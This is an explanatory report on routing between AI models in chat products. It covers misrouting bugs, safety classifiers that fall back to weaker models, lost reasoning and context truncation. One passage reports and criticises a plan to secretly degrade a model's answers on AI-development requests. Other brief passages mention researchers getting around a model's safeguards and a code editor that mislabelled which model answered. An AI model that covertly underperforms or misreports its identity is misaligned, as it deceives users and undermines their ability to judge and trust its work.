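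By late October 2026, most paying users set the amount of thinking with a slider. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, GPT-6 Sol serves every level from Instant to Extra High, and GPT-6 Astra serves the Pro level. This partly carries out OpenAI's 2025 plan to merge its fast model and its reasoning model. The Business plan still has a setting that adds thinking automatically. Free and Go users have a Think button for harder questions, which uses the same model as their ordinary chats. OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about which model that is. The release notes listed GPT-6 Luna for these users from 8 October, but the help page lists GPT-5.6 Luna.

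A slider prevents a broken autoswitcher from sending a difficult question to the wrong model, but users have to judge the difficulty themselves. Someone who leaves the slider on Instant for a tax question misroutes it just as a poor router would.

The model can also change without the user changing any settings. On the $200 Pro plan, ChatGPT switches from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort once the user reaches a weekly limit. In July 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 Instant Mini solely to take over after a rate limit, and left it out of the model menu. These switches follow OpenAI's policy, so they are not misrouting, but they can look like misrouting to a user who asks the same question on Monday and again on Friday.

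### Anthropic's context-window routing bug

Anthropic's fault arose among servers that were all supposed to provide the same model. The company runs Claude on three kinds of hardware and sells access directly and through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. It says it aims to give users equally good answers whichever hardware handles the request.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing failure in Claude Sonnet 4. The company was preparing servers for a context window of one million tokens, the word fragments that models process. From 5 August, a bug sent some short requests to those servers, where they received worse answers. At first, the bug affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

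On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the method of spreading requests across servers so that none is overloaded. The change unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, twenty times the initial share. Load balancing is safe only among interchangeable servers. Because these servers were not interchangeable, a change that would otherwise have affected only speed affected the quality of the answers.

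The postmortem does not explain why servers configured for long contexts handled short requests badly. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, guessed that these servers ran a version of the model with different training. If so, two versions were answering under one name, and the short requests were misrouted in the strict sense. If the servers differed only in configuration, the same model was behaving differently on them, though customers would have had the same experience either way.

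Anthropic's use of session pinning concentrated the bad replies on fewer users. Once the wrong server had answered a request, follow-up messages were likely to return to it. Suppose 1,000 customers each send 20 messages, and 0.8 percent of the messages, 160 in all, go to the wrong server. If the system chose a server afresh for every message, the 160 would fall across about 148 conversations, most of them with a single bad reply. If every conversation stayed on its first server, eight customers would receive all 160 bad replies. Anthropic's system was somewhere between these extremes.

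About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. This is higher than the peak of 16 percent of requests because a user may send hundreds of requests and is counted if even one is misrouted. The 30 percent figure doesn't show how many people had a whole session spoiled.

The fault was much rarer on other platforms. It peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI. A developer who tried to reproduce a complaint there would almost certainly have failed. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared, and finished rolling it out on its own platform by 16 September.

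### Two more bugs at the same time

In late August Anthropic introduced two more bugs, neither of which involved routing. One was a faulty setting on some servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer.

The other bug affected how a model picks its next token. The model gives every candidate a probability and then draws at random from the most likely ones. Anthropic used an approximate method to find those candidates quickly, but it sometimes returned completely wrong ones. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until August, when engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The errors occurred only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). They also depended on which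 operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could therefore succeed and then fail a moment later without going to a different model.

### Why the evaluations missed the routing fault

Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. None of this revealed the degradation that users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can still succeed. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. And the evaluations were noisy, which makes a fault that affects few requests hard to detect.

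Suppose the right servers answer 80 percent of test questions correctly and the wrong ones 60 percent. These rates are hypothetical, but the shares of misrouted requests come from Anthropic.

| Share of requests misrouted | Correct on the right servers | Correct on the wrong servers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 80% | 60% | 79.8% |
| 16% | 80% | 60% | 76.8% |

A test of 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The initial fall of 0.2 points would be too small to detect, and the fall at the worst hour would be barely detectable, even though customers on the wrong servers would be getting twice as many wrong answers as everyone else.

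Splitting the results by server makes the fault obvious if enough questions reach each group. With 0.8 percent misrouted, only about eight of 1,000 questions would reach the wrong servers, too few to judge. An engineer can instead send 500 questions directly to each type of server. The 20-point gap would then be more than three times the margin of error. Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch faults like this one. An average over all production traffic could still hide a small fault, so the evaluations need to record which servers answered.

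### Complaints that contradict each other

A router that misclassifies a question makes the same mistake whenever it gets that question. If the shop's router rates warranty questions as easier than they are, customers who ask them will complain month after month, and an engineer who resends one of their messages will probably see the same bad choice. If the cause is an outage or a load-balancing error, she may resend the message an hour later and get an excellent answer. Complaints caused by these faults cluster by time, platform or session rather than by subject.

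Anthropic received reports of this kind in early August but could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. After 29 August, many more users had trouble while others saw nothing wrong, and the company did not immediately connect the rise in complaints to a routine load-balancing change. The decline in quality looked random because three bugs were causing different symptoms on different platforms.

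This pattern can also make users suspect that a company is saving money at busy times. Anthropic denied this, writing that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The postmortem supports the denial with a detailed account of accidental causes, but users who see only the answers cannot tell whether a drop in quality was accidental or a deliberate way to save money.

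Contradictory complaints can also arise without a routing fault. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code again described different problems depending on when they used it and which features they used. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the cause was three overlapping product changes, each affecting a different portion of traffic on its own schedule, while the underlying model stayed the same.

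To separate these causes, an engineer needs a record of which model the router chose, which model and server answered, and which product version was in use. If the chosen model differs from the one that answered, the fault lies in operation rather than in the router's choice. In Anthropic's case, the model names might have matched on every request, and only the server type would have shown the fault.

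## Safety classifiers that switch the model

A safety classifier can stop the chosen model and cause a different one to answer the customer, even when the router chose well and every server works. Anthropic and OpenAI both switch models this way on purpose. Switching fails when a harmless request triggers the classifier, when a dangerous one doesn't, or when the software around the models hides the switch.

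### From a flag to another model's answer

Suppose the shop's large model is Claude Fable 5, and the shop's software sends it requests through Anthropic's programming interface (API). A classifier wrongly flags the customer's question about acid fumes.

The refusal has HTTP status 200, the usual success code. According to Anthropic's developer guide, one field gives "refusal" as the reason the model stopped, and another usually names the policy area, such as cybersecurity, biology or the development of competing AI models. If the classifier acted before the model wrote anything, the response contains no text.

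If the shop has switched fallback on, it can either name up to three models to try in order or let Anthropic choose one for each policy area. The final response identifies the model that answered, marks where one model's output ends and the other's begins, and lists every attempt.

A classifier can also interrupt Fable partway through a reply. If the shop streams replies, showing the words as the model writes them, the fallback model continues from the text so far without seeing Fable's reasoning. The customer then reads an answer that two models wrote. If the shop waits for complete replies, the API drops the unfinished text and the fallback model writes the whole answer.

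After a fallback, the API pins the conversation to the fallback model for about an hour by storing a hash of the text (a short code computed from it) with that model's name. Without pinning, the classifier would probably stop Fable again on every turn, because the flagged message is still part of the conversation. But Anthropic describes the pinning as best-effort and warns developers that the API may try the original model again at any time.

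In Anthropic's own apps, by contrast, fallback is on by default, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. After a switch, users see a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until they change it back. If they turn automatic switching off, a flag pauses the conversation and they choose whether to edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

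The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. If a customer asks about postage and attaches the safety data sheet for her descaler, the data sheet could trigger a switch to another model.

Which model the conversation switches to depends on the original model and the policy area, because Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to what it can do. The table draws on that help page and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

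| Model the user chose | Cybersecurity flag | Biology flag | AI-development flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback |

### A refusal that looks like a success

Fallback is off by default in the API. Until the shop configures it, monitoring software that counts error codes will show every request as successful while some customers get an empty reply. Anthropic warns developers about this and tells them to check the reason the model stopped. In batch jobs, where a company submits many requests at once, the API marks refused items as "succeeded".

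In one comparable case, if OpenAI detects suspicious cybersecurity activity above a certain threshold, it may temporarily revoke a customer's access to some models, and the API then returns the error code "cyber_policy". A shop that watched only for errors would notice this block but not Anthropic's.

Switching fallback on for the main conversation does not switch it on for calls that a tool makes to another model. If the shop's refund tool calls Fable to read a warranty, that call needs its own fallback setting. Code that repeats failed requests also needs to include the setting, because those requests are the most likely to need fallback.

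If the fallback model is overloaded or at its rate limit, the API does not try it and returns the original refusal, with a hint about which model to contact directly. The customer with the acid question would get an answer on a quiet morning and a refusal on a busy afternoon. The assistant would seem to her to have become stricter, although no rule or classifier had changed.

Anthropic advises developers to buy enough capacity on the fallback model for the refusals they expect. Pinning increases the capacity they need. If 50 of the shop's conversations fall back every hour and each continues for ten more turns, the fallback model receives about 550 requests an hour instead of 50.

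Pinned turns can also distort the alarm that Anthropic recommends, which compares the number of refusals with the number of answers from fallback models. Suppose the fallback model answers only 40 of the 50 flagged requests but also handles 400 pinned turns. A simple count gives 440 fallback answers against 50 refusals, which hides the ten customers who got no answer. The shop has to leave pinned turns out of the count.

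### Claude Fable 5 at launch

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it presented fallback as a compromise between refusing requests and delaying the model. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 was far better for users than a refusal. It tuned the classifiers to be cautious because it wanted to release the model quickly.

On average, under 5 percent of sessions had a fallback, but the rate varied widely by subject. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. As a result, people who asked it to interpret a lab result or explain a symptom usually got an answer from Opus. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

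Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. The earlier release helped programmers and financial analysts, but biologists paid for the model and had most of their questions answered by a weaker one.

In *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the research firm Forrester raised a different objection, that customers depend on the safeguards but don't operate them. A shop can choose its fallback model, but Anthropic decides which questions go to that model.

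### A hidden limit on AI-development requests

Fable 5 also launched with a hidden restriction. Willison (2026) quoted the original passage from the model's system card, which said Anthropic planned to make Fable's answers less effective, without telling the user, when requests were about developing the most advanced language models. Examples included building training systems and designing AI chips. Anthropic could do this by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or using a lightly retrained version. It expected to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

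According to its revised *System Card* (2026), Anthropic wanted a restriction of this kind because it feared speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. It was unsure how serious that risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical limit would also restrict people who ignored the terms.

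The reaction was hostile, even among people who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House policy adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the case that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so AI would still advance but power would become more concentrated.

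Howard's objection applies equally to visible and hidden restrictions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable, but that hiding the limit was a serious mistake.

Anthropic reversed course within two days. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged AI-development requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. In a statement that Willison reproduced, the company said it had hidden the original safeguard so that it could release the model quickly with very few false positives. It said a visible safeguard takes longer to build because it must withstand people probing for its limits, while a hidden one can be narrower. In the rest of the statement, quoted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic warned of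 more false positives while it improved its classifiers.

This is a real advantage of secrecy, but secrecy also makes each remaining mistake more harmful. An engineer who sees a fallback knows that a weaker model answered and can appeal or go elsewhere. If Fable had secretly given her worse code, she might have spent days looking for the fault in her own work. Outsiders also couldn't have checked Anthropic's estimate of 0.03 percent.

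Goldman's report distinguishes the hidden limit from the visible fallbacks, but some other accounts confuse them. Tech Jack Solutions, for example, claims that before 11 June Fable silently switched to Opus 4.8 on biology-related requests as well. Anthropic had stated in the original system card that users would see the fallbacks for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that the hidden limit involved no fallback to another model.

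Someone searching the logs for a cause could identify a visible fallback from the recorded model names, but not the hidden limit, which would have left Fable's name on every answer. Such a limit is not specific to multi-model systems, because a company could also impose one on a product with only one model.

### Stricter in July, looser in August

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The model returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier, described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

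Anthropic's own tests suggested that the technique had exposed little, because several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, found the same software vulnerabilities. By the company's account, programmers had to accept more false alarms to stop Fable from doing something that weaker models could already do. Anthropic developed the classifier with the government, which lifted the controls on 30 June, so the change may have had more political than technical value.

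Many false alarms are intentional. Anthropic sets its classifiers to catch some requests that it considers probably harmless, and calls this the "safety margin". A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a slightly disguised dangerous request is more likely to fall inside the margin than to slip past the classifier, and a minor trick may unlock only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

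The safety margin makes misrouting harder to define. Sending the harmless question about acid fumes to Opus may result from settings that Anthropic knowingly chose, even though it looks like an error. A customer cannot tell from the notice whether the classifier misclassified her question or worked as planned.

Even with a wide margin, classifiers do not catch everything. Anthropic acknowledges that they sometimes miss dangerous content and that people can trick them. These misses are harder to find than false alarms because the model does not switch and no notice appears. Users report harmless questions that a classifier stopped, but someone who obtains dangerous help has no reason to complain. Complaints therefore push companies towards looser filters, and a company has to test its classifiers deliberately to learn how much more dangerous content looser ones would miss.

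In early August Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the change reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's testing. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, described harmless uses in more detail with help from outside experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. Everyday questions about health and school biology now mostly stay with Fable.

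Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Anthropic does not recommend Fable for professional biology research or drug development. The company argues that useful and harmful work can look alike in these fields. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom.

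The 85 percent drop covers all biology fallbacks, mistaken or not. If there were 1,000 before the change, about 150 would remain, but the figure does not show how many of those 150 involved harmless questions. The drop does suggest that most of the earlier fallbacks involved questions Anthropic was willing to let Fable answer two months later. The company says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it does not say what share of these requests the classifier misses.

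Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that some users could expect roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Joseph Perla, who founded a routing company, told Axios that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to depend less on Claude. His business gains when customers split their requests among several providers, but the complaint matches what Anthropic had acknowledged.

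Anthropic's pricing also suggests that false positives remain common in cybersecurity. Since September, the company has charged for biology and AI development refusals that arrive before any output, and it measures few false positives in those fields. It does not charge for such refusals in cybersecurity. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* still described automatic switching for both cybersecurity and biology.

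### How rare false alarms add up

Anthropic's launch figure of under 5 percent refers to sessions, and it includes correct flags as well as false ones. For an individual user, the risk depends heavily on the length of the session. If a classifier wrongly flags a turn with probability p, and turns are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n turns is

1 − (1 − p)^n

This example uses a hypothetical false-positive rate of 0.25 percent per turn, or one turn in 400, which produces a session figure close to Anthropic's. The last column assumes that a conversation stays on the fallback model after its first false alarm, as it does in Anthropic's apps unless the user switches back.

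| Length of session | Sessions with at least one false alarm | Share of all turns that the fallback model answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 turns | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| 200 turns | 39% | 21% |

A 20-turn session is a fairly long chat, while an agent that edits software can easily take 200 turns. The same classifier would rarely interrupt the chat but would interrupt about two in five of the agent's runs. In these long runs, the classifier misjudges one turn in 400, but because of pinning, the weaker model answers about one turn in five.

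Turns are not independent, because a person who asks one question about toxins will probably ask another. Suppose one session in ten is about biology and has a false-positive rate of 2.5 percent per turn, while the other nine never trigger the classifier. The average rate is still 0.25 percent per turn. About 4.0 percent of 20-turn sessions would have a false alarm, nearly the same as before, but only 9.9 percent of 200-turn sessions would. More than 99 percent of the 200-turn biology sessions would have at least one.

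A company's average fallback rate across all sessions is therefore a poor predictor of how often a particular customer will see fallbacks. A shop that sells coffee machines might see almost none, while one that sells laboratory supplies might see them in nearly every long conversation.

### OpenAI's switches for distress and hacking

OpenAI began switching models for safety before Anthropic did with Fable, and for a different reason. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model. Signs of acute distress would trigger the switch, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI said that in its tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

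OpenAI moved vulnerable users to a model it considered more careful, whereas Anthropic moves suspicious requests to a model less able to help with an attack. A false alarm in ChatGPT won't necessarily produce a less capable answer, but the reply may be slower and sound different, which matters to someone who chose a model for its tone.

Later that month, users of GPT-4o, an older model that many people were fond of, reacted strongly to the change. Nick Turley of OpenAI replied, in the post that Willison reproduced, that the system routed each message separately and that any switch was temporary. This limits the effect of a false alarm, but it also means a conversation can move back and forth between models, and users had to ask to find out which one was active. OpenAI later sent the sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant to make replies quicker, according to TMCnet's *GPT-5 Instant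 Expands Support for Sensitive Conversations*.

OpenAI handles suspected hacking more like Anthropic does. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how classifiers send high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026, to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. The company expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* warned that developers and security professionals might be affected while the company calibrated the classifiers. To address this, OpenAI let such users verify themselves.

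At first, some users did not see the switch. In February, one of them wrote in a Hacker News post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), that the tool had suddenly become slower and felt different. He turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 had answered. This is a single report, but OpenAI said it planned to add notices telling people about the rerouting, according to a statement quoted in a user's post in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* on OpenAI's community forum.

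The developer Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that by the end of April, users could see a notice in the product as well as the model's name in the logs. He also writes that if an account was flagged repeatedly, OpenAI rerouted all its requests until the user completed verification or the restriction expired. A developer with such an account would get the weaker model even for a spelling correction, while a colleague who sent the same text might get the stronger one. Someone investigating the difference would have to compare accounts as well as messages.

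With GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave users more control over some requests about cybersecurity or biology. OpenAI may show a message that a request needs additional safety checks, which can take extra time, and offer a retry on a faster model that may handle complex requests less well. Users can wait or switch, and Claude users have a similar choice after turning automatic switching off.

### When another company's product hides the switch

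Anthropic shows its notice and label in its own apps, but people who use Claude through another company's product see only what that product displays. On the forum of Cursor, a code editor, a user who suspected that some of his runs were falling back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 asked whether the editor indicated when this happened. Someone who was apparently on Cursor's staff confirmed that it did not. The editor continued to show the request as Fable 5 even if Opus had taken over in the middle of an answer. Opus appeared only in the usage or billing breakdown, after the work was done.

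The user paid the correct rate for each model, but his screen did not accurately show which model was running. If he judged Fable by those runs, his judgment would be partly based on Opus's output.

A developer can also hide a switch by accident. When a reply streams, its first message names the model that has started to answer. If a classifier stops Fable halfway through, a program that reads only that first name will attribute the whole reply to Fable. Pinned turns contain no marker for a change of model, because no model declined them, so a program that looks only for markers will report one switch and then attribute the next hour of Opus answers to Fable.

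## What is lost from a conversation when the model changes

When a safety classifier stops Claude Fable from answering the customer's question about acid fumes, an Opus model takes over the conversation. By then Fable may have looked up the order, read the warranty and concluded that a cracked tank qualifies for a refund. Opus can continue from there only if it receives the material Fable was working with.

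### What the next model needs

| Part of the conversation | Example in the shop | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|
| Visible text | The customer's messages and the assistant's replies | Survives if the application sends it |
| System prompt | The shop's instructions, including the 100-dollar refund limit | Survives if the application sends it |
| Tool calls and results | The order lookup and what it returned | Survive if complete; an interrupted call may not |
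| Hidden reasoning | Why the warranty covers a cracked tank | Survives only if the new model can read it |
| Cached state | Saved computation from reading the conversation earlier | Lost |

The first three parts are mostly text. An application that keeps the history itself already sends them with every message, so it can just as easily send them to a different model. But formats differ between companies, so the software behind *ContinuityBench* has to extract the system prompt and relabel the messages when it passes a conversation from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic one. Other applications leave the history on the provider's servers and send only the newest message, so if that provider fails, they have no history to forward.

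Many models write out hidden reasoning before they answer. According to *Thinking*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted form. The developer can read a summary at most, but sends the encrypted original back with the next message so that the model can build on it. Anthropic's servers decrypt the reasoning, so a failover to another company's model loses all of it.

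Cached state is computation that a provider saves after reading a conversation, which lets it charge much less for reading the same text again. *Claude Code Costs Act II* (Bala, 2026) measured the traffic of Anthropic's programming tool and reported that each cache can be used by only one model. After a switch, the new model therefore has to read the whole conversation from the beginning.

### Which Claude models can read another's reasoning

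When a conversation switches between Anthropic models, whether reasoning is kept depends on the direction of the switch. The table shows the rules for four recent models in late November 2026, on Anthropic's API and the Google-managed version of Claude.

| Model that wrote the reasoning | Fable 5.2 can read it | Opus 5.5 can read it | Sonnet 5.5 can read it | Haiku 5.5 can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
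| Fable 5.2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Opus 5.5 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Haiku 5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Reasoning carries over when a conversation moves from a smaller model to a larger one, but not the other way. Safety fallbacks from Fable move the conversation to a smaller Opus model, so Fable's reasoning is lost. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, blocks about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 by Anthropic's count, so fewer conversations should lose reasoning this way.

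Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* says the restriction is meant to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a new model on a more advanced model's output without permission. Reasoning is especially valuable for this purpose, so Anthropic limits its transfer to less capable models with weaker safeguards. Honest customers also lose the reasoning when their conversations fall back to such a model.

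The loss can be temporary if developers keep sending the encrypted reasoning after a switch, as Anthropic advises. The API removes whatever the current model can't read, at no charge, and a later model that can read it still receives it. If a developer deletes the unreadable parts from the history, the loss is permanent. Users can also cause switches, since Anthropic lets them change the model at any point in a chat.

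It is unclear how much the missing reasoning harms the answers, and Anthropic gives no figures for quality. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* states that the new model plans again without that reasoning, which can make the first reply after the switch slower and more expensive. Many older Claude models, including every Haiku model up to 4.5, never kept reasoning from earlier turns, so switching models between two messages lost no more than staying with the same model would have.

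The shop faces more risk when the visible text gives a conclusion without the reasons for it. Fable might have found the relevant clause deep in the warranty but written only that the customer was covered. Opus would then have the promise but not the clause behind it, and might interpret the warranty differently. The risk is greatest when the model changes between a tool call and its result, because the first model is still partway through its reasoning. Anthropic requires developers to return the reasoning at that point, though this is optional between ordinary messages.

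### Losing the reasoning without changing the model

A failover can lose reasoning even if the same model takes over. On Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that created the reasoning, or one linked to it, can read it. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same organisation on the same platform, whether that is its own, Amazon's or Google's. Suppose the shop buys Fable 5.2 from Anthropic and keeps an Amazon account in reserve. Unless the shop has linked the two accounts, an outage at Anthropic would move the conversation to the same model on Amazon, which could not read the earlier reasoning. The API would report no error, but the next reply might take longer and use more tokens.

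Editing the conversation history has a similar effect. Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* explains that each piece of reasoning is valid only with the exact system prompt, tools and messages that came before it. Without a check on this, someone could change the earlier text to make Claude print its reasoning. Anthropic began enforcing the check for new accounts in August 2026 and applies it to every account on Fable 5.2.

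A router can easily break this rule by accident. If it rewrites the system prompt at each switch, perhaps to insert the name of the current model, all the reasoning in the conversation becomes invalid. By default the API rejects the request, and retrying it produces the same error. The developer can ask the API to drop the invalid reasoning instead. A better solution is to leave the original prompt alone and add the new instruction at the point in the conversation where it starts to apply.

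### When a reply stops halfway

When a classifier interrupts Fable partway through a reply, fragments of the reply remain, and Anthropic tells developers which ones to send back on the customer's next turn.

| Fragment from before the switch | On the next turn |
|---|---|
| Visible text | Keep |
| Hidden reasoning | Drop |
| Call to a tool that the shop runs | Drop |
| Call to a tool that Anthropic runs, with its result | Keep |
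| Call to a tool that Anthropic runs, without a result | Drop |
| The marker showing where the model changed | Keep in exactly the same place |

The API uses the marker's position to check the reasoning on either side of it, and can reject a request if the marker has moved. Anything the second model wrote after the marker stays.

The rule about the shop's own tools can lead to a duplicate refund if the shop's software issues each refund as soon as the call appears in the stream, without waiting for Fable to finish. If the classifier then stops Fable, the customer already has her money, but the call disappears from the history passed to Opus, which could refund her again. The shop can prevent this by waiting for the reply to finish before acting on it.

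Streaming also changes how much Opus receives. When Opus continues a streamed answer, the API passes on only Fable's visible text from that answer. If Fable had searched the web before the interruption, Opus would continue without the search results. The results do stay in the response and go back with the next turn.

Without streaming, Opus starts the answer from the beginning. This avoids an answer whose two halves disagree, but it discards work the shop still pays for. The answer to the same question can therefore depend on whether streaming is on, even though that setting seems to affect only the display.

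Images can also lose detail. Some models shrink large images before reading them, which could hide a hairline crack in the customer's photo. A developer can forbid shrinking for a particular image, but the API then rejects the whole request if any named fallback model would shrink it, even if no fallback is needed.

### Paying to read the conversation again

Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Fable 5.2, but $0.20 per million for text it reads from the cache. A conversation of 150,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel, costs $0.03 to read from the cache and $1.20 otherwise. If the conversation moves to Fable 5.2 from another model, reading it on the first turn costs $1.20.

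For safety fallbacks, Anthropic refunds much of this extra cost through a fallback credit. It applies the credit automatically when its own software handles the retry. Developers who write their own retry code have to claim the credit, under conditions set out in AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*. The retry must come within five minutes, on the same platform, with the same system prompt, messages and tools, and can add only the unfinished reply. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* notes that not every refusal comes with a credit.

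These conditions discourage useful edits. The shop loses the credit if it removes the customer's old address before passing the conversation on, or if it shortens the history to fit a smaller model.

### A long history meets a smaller model

Models also differ in the size of their context windows. Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, has a window of one million tokens, nearly eight times as large as a window of 128,000. A router that sends requests to models with both window sizes has to either choose a model based on the conversation's length or limit every conversation to the smaller window. Otherwise the same request will succeed or fail depending on which model receives it.

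Suppose the customer runs a café and has spent a week sorting out a dozen machines with the assistant, attaching manuals and invoices. The conversation has reached 150,000 tokens when the large model becomes unavailable, and the backup has a context window of 128,000. The shop reserves 8,000 of those for the reply, which leaves 120,000 for the history, so 30,000 tokens must be removed.

Three instructions matter. The refund limit is in the system prompt, which fills the first 2,000 tokens. The customer's request not to use her old address comes right after the system prompt. At about token 75,000, she asks the shop to email her and never phone.

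| Way of cutting | Tokens removed | Refund limit | Old address | Email only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut from the very start | 0 to 30,000 | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Keep the system prompt, cut the oldest messages | 2,000 to 32,000 | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Keep both ends, cut the middle | 60,000 to 90,000 | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Replace the oldest messages with a 2,000-token summary | 2,000 to 34,000 | Kept | Kept only if the summary mentions it | Kept |
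| Reject the request | None | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Only rejection preserves all three instructions, but it leaves the customer without an answer. With every other method, the model gives a normal-looking reply, though nothing in its input indicates what is missing.

The loss also grows as the conversation continues. If the shop keeps cutting the oldest messages, the request to use email disappears after about another 43,000 tokens. The customer might then get a phone call days after the switch, when nobody connects the call with an outage.

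The same conversation can take up a different number of tokens on different models. A sample response in Anthropic's fallback guide lists the same request as 535 tokens on Fable 5 and 412 on Opus 4.8. At that ratio, 150,000 Fable tokens would be about 116,000 Opus tokens, and the café owner's conversation would fit after all. Removing unreadable reasoning can also make room, since newer Claude models keep old reasoning in the history, where it counts towards the context window.

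How a model fails near the limit of its context window depends on its age. Suppose the history takes up 125,000 tokens of a 128,000-token window and the shop allows 8,000 for the reply. Under the rule Anthropic applies to its older models, the API would reject the request. On Claude 4.5 and later models, it accepts the request and stops the reply if the window fills up, which here would happen after 3,000 tokens. A shop that expects an error could send the customer an incomplete answer.

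### What ContinuityBench measured

*ContinuityBench*, published in July 2026, tests whether a fact given to one model is still available after a failover to another. The researchers wrote 150 artificial conversations of 7 to 11 messages. The first message contains a fact, such as a made-up name for a currency, and the last one asks for it, with unrelated small talk in between. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini handled each conversation until the final question. The software then simulated an outage and sent the question to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

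The researchers ran the set five times, for a total of 750 failovers. When the software forwarded the full history, Claude gave the right fact in 744 cases (99.2 percent) and left out a detail, such as the day in a date, in the other six. When the software forwarded only the last message, Claude gave the right fact in none of the 750.

The zero is weak evidence about real products, because the baseline never sent the model the made-up word it was supposed to recall. The researchers call this baseline the industry standard, yet they also write that LiteLLM and Portkey, two gateways, forward the identical request to the next provider. Requests in the format these products use normally contain the whole conversation, so an ordinary gateway would probably score much closer to 99 percent than to zero. The baseline does represent applications that leave their conversation history with the provider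 that failed.

A weak baseline also makes the gateway from the researchers' own company, Metriqual, look better, because that gateway forwards conversation histories. The researchers published their test software, so others can run it against a real gateway.

The 99.2 percent figure also comes from easy conditions. The conversations were only 1 to 3 kilobytes long, perhaps 250 to 750 tokens, so none came near the limit of a context window. They used no tools, and neither model produced hidden reasoning that could have been lost. Recalling a stated fact is also much easier than taking over an unfinished task, where the models tested by Li and colleagues often fell short even with the full history.

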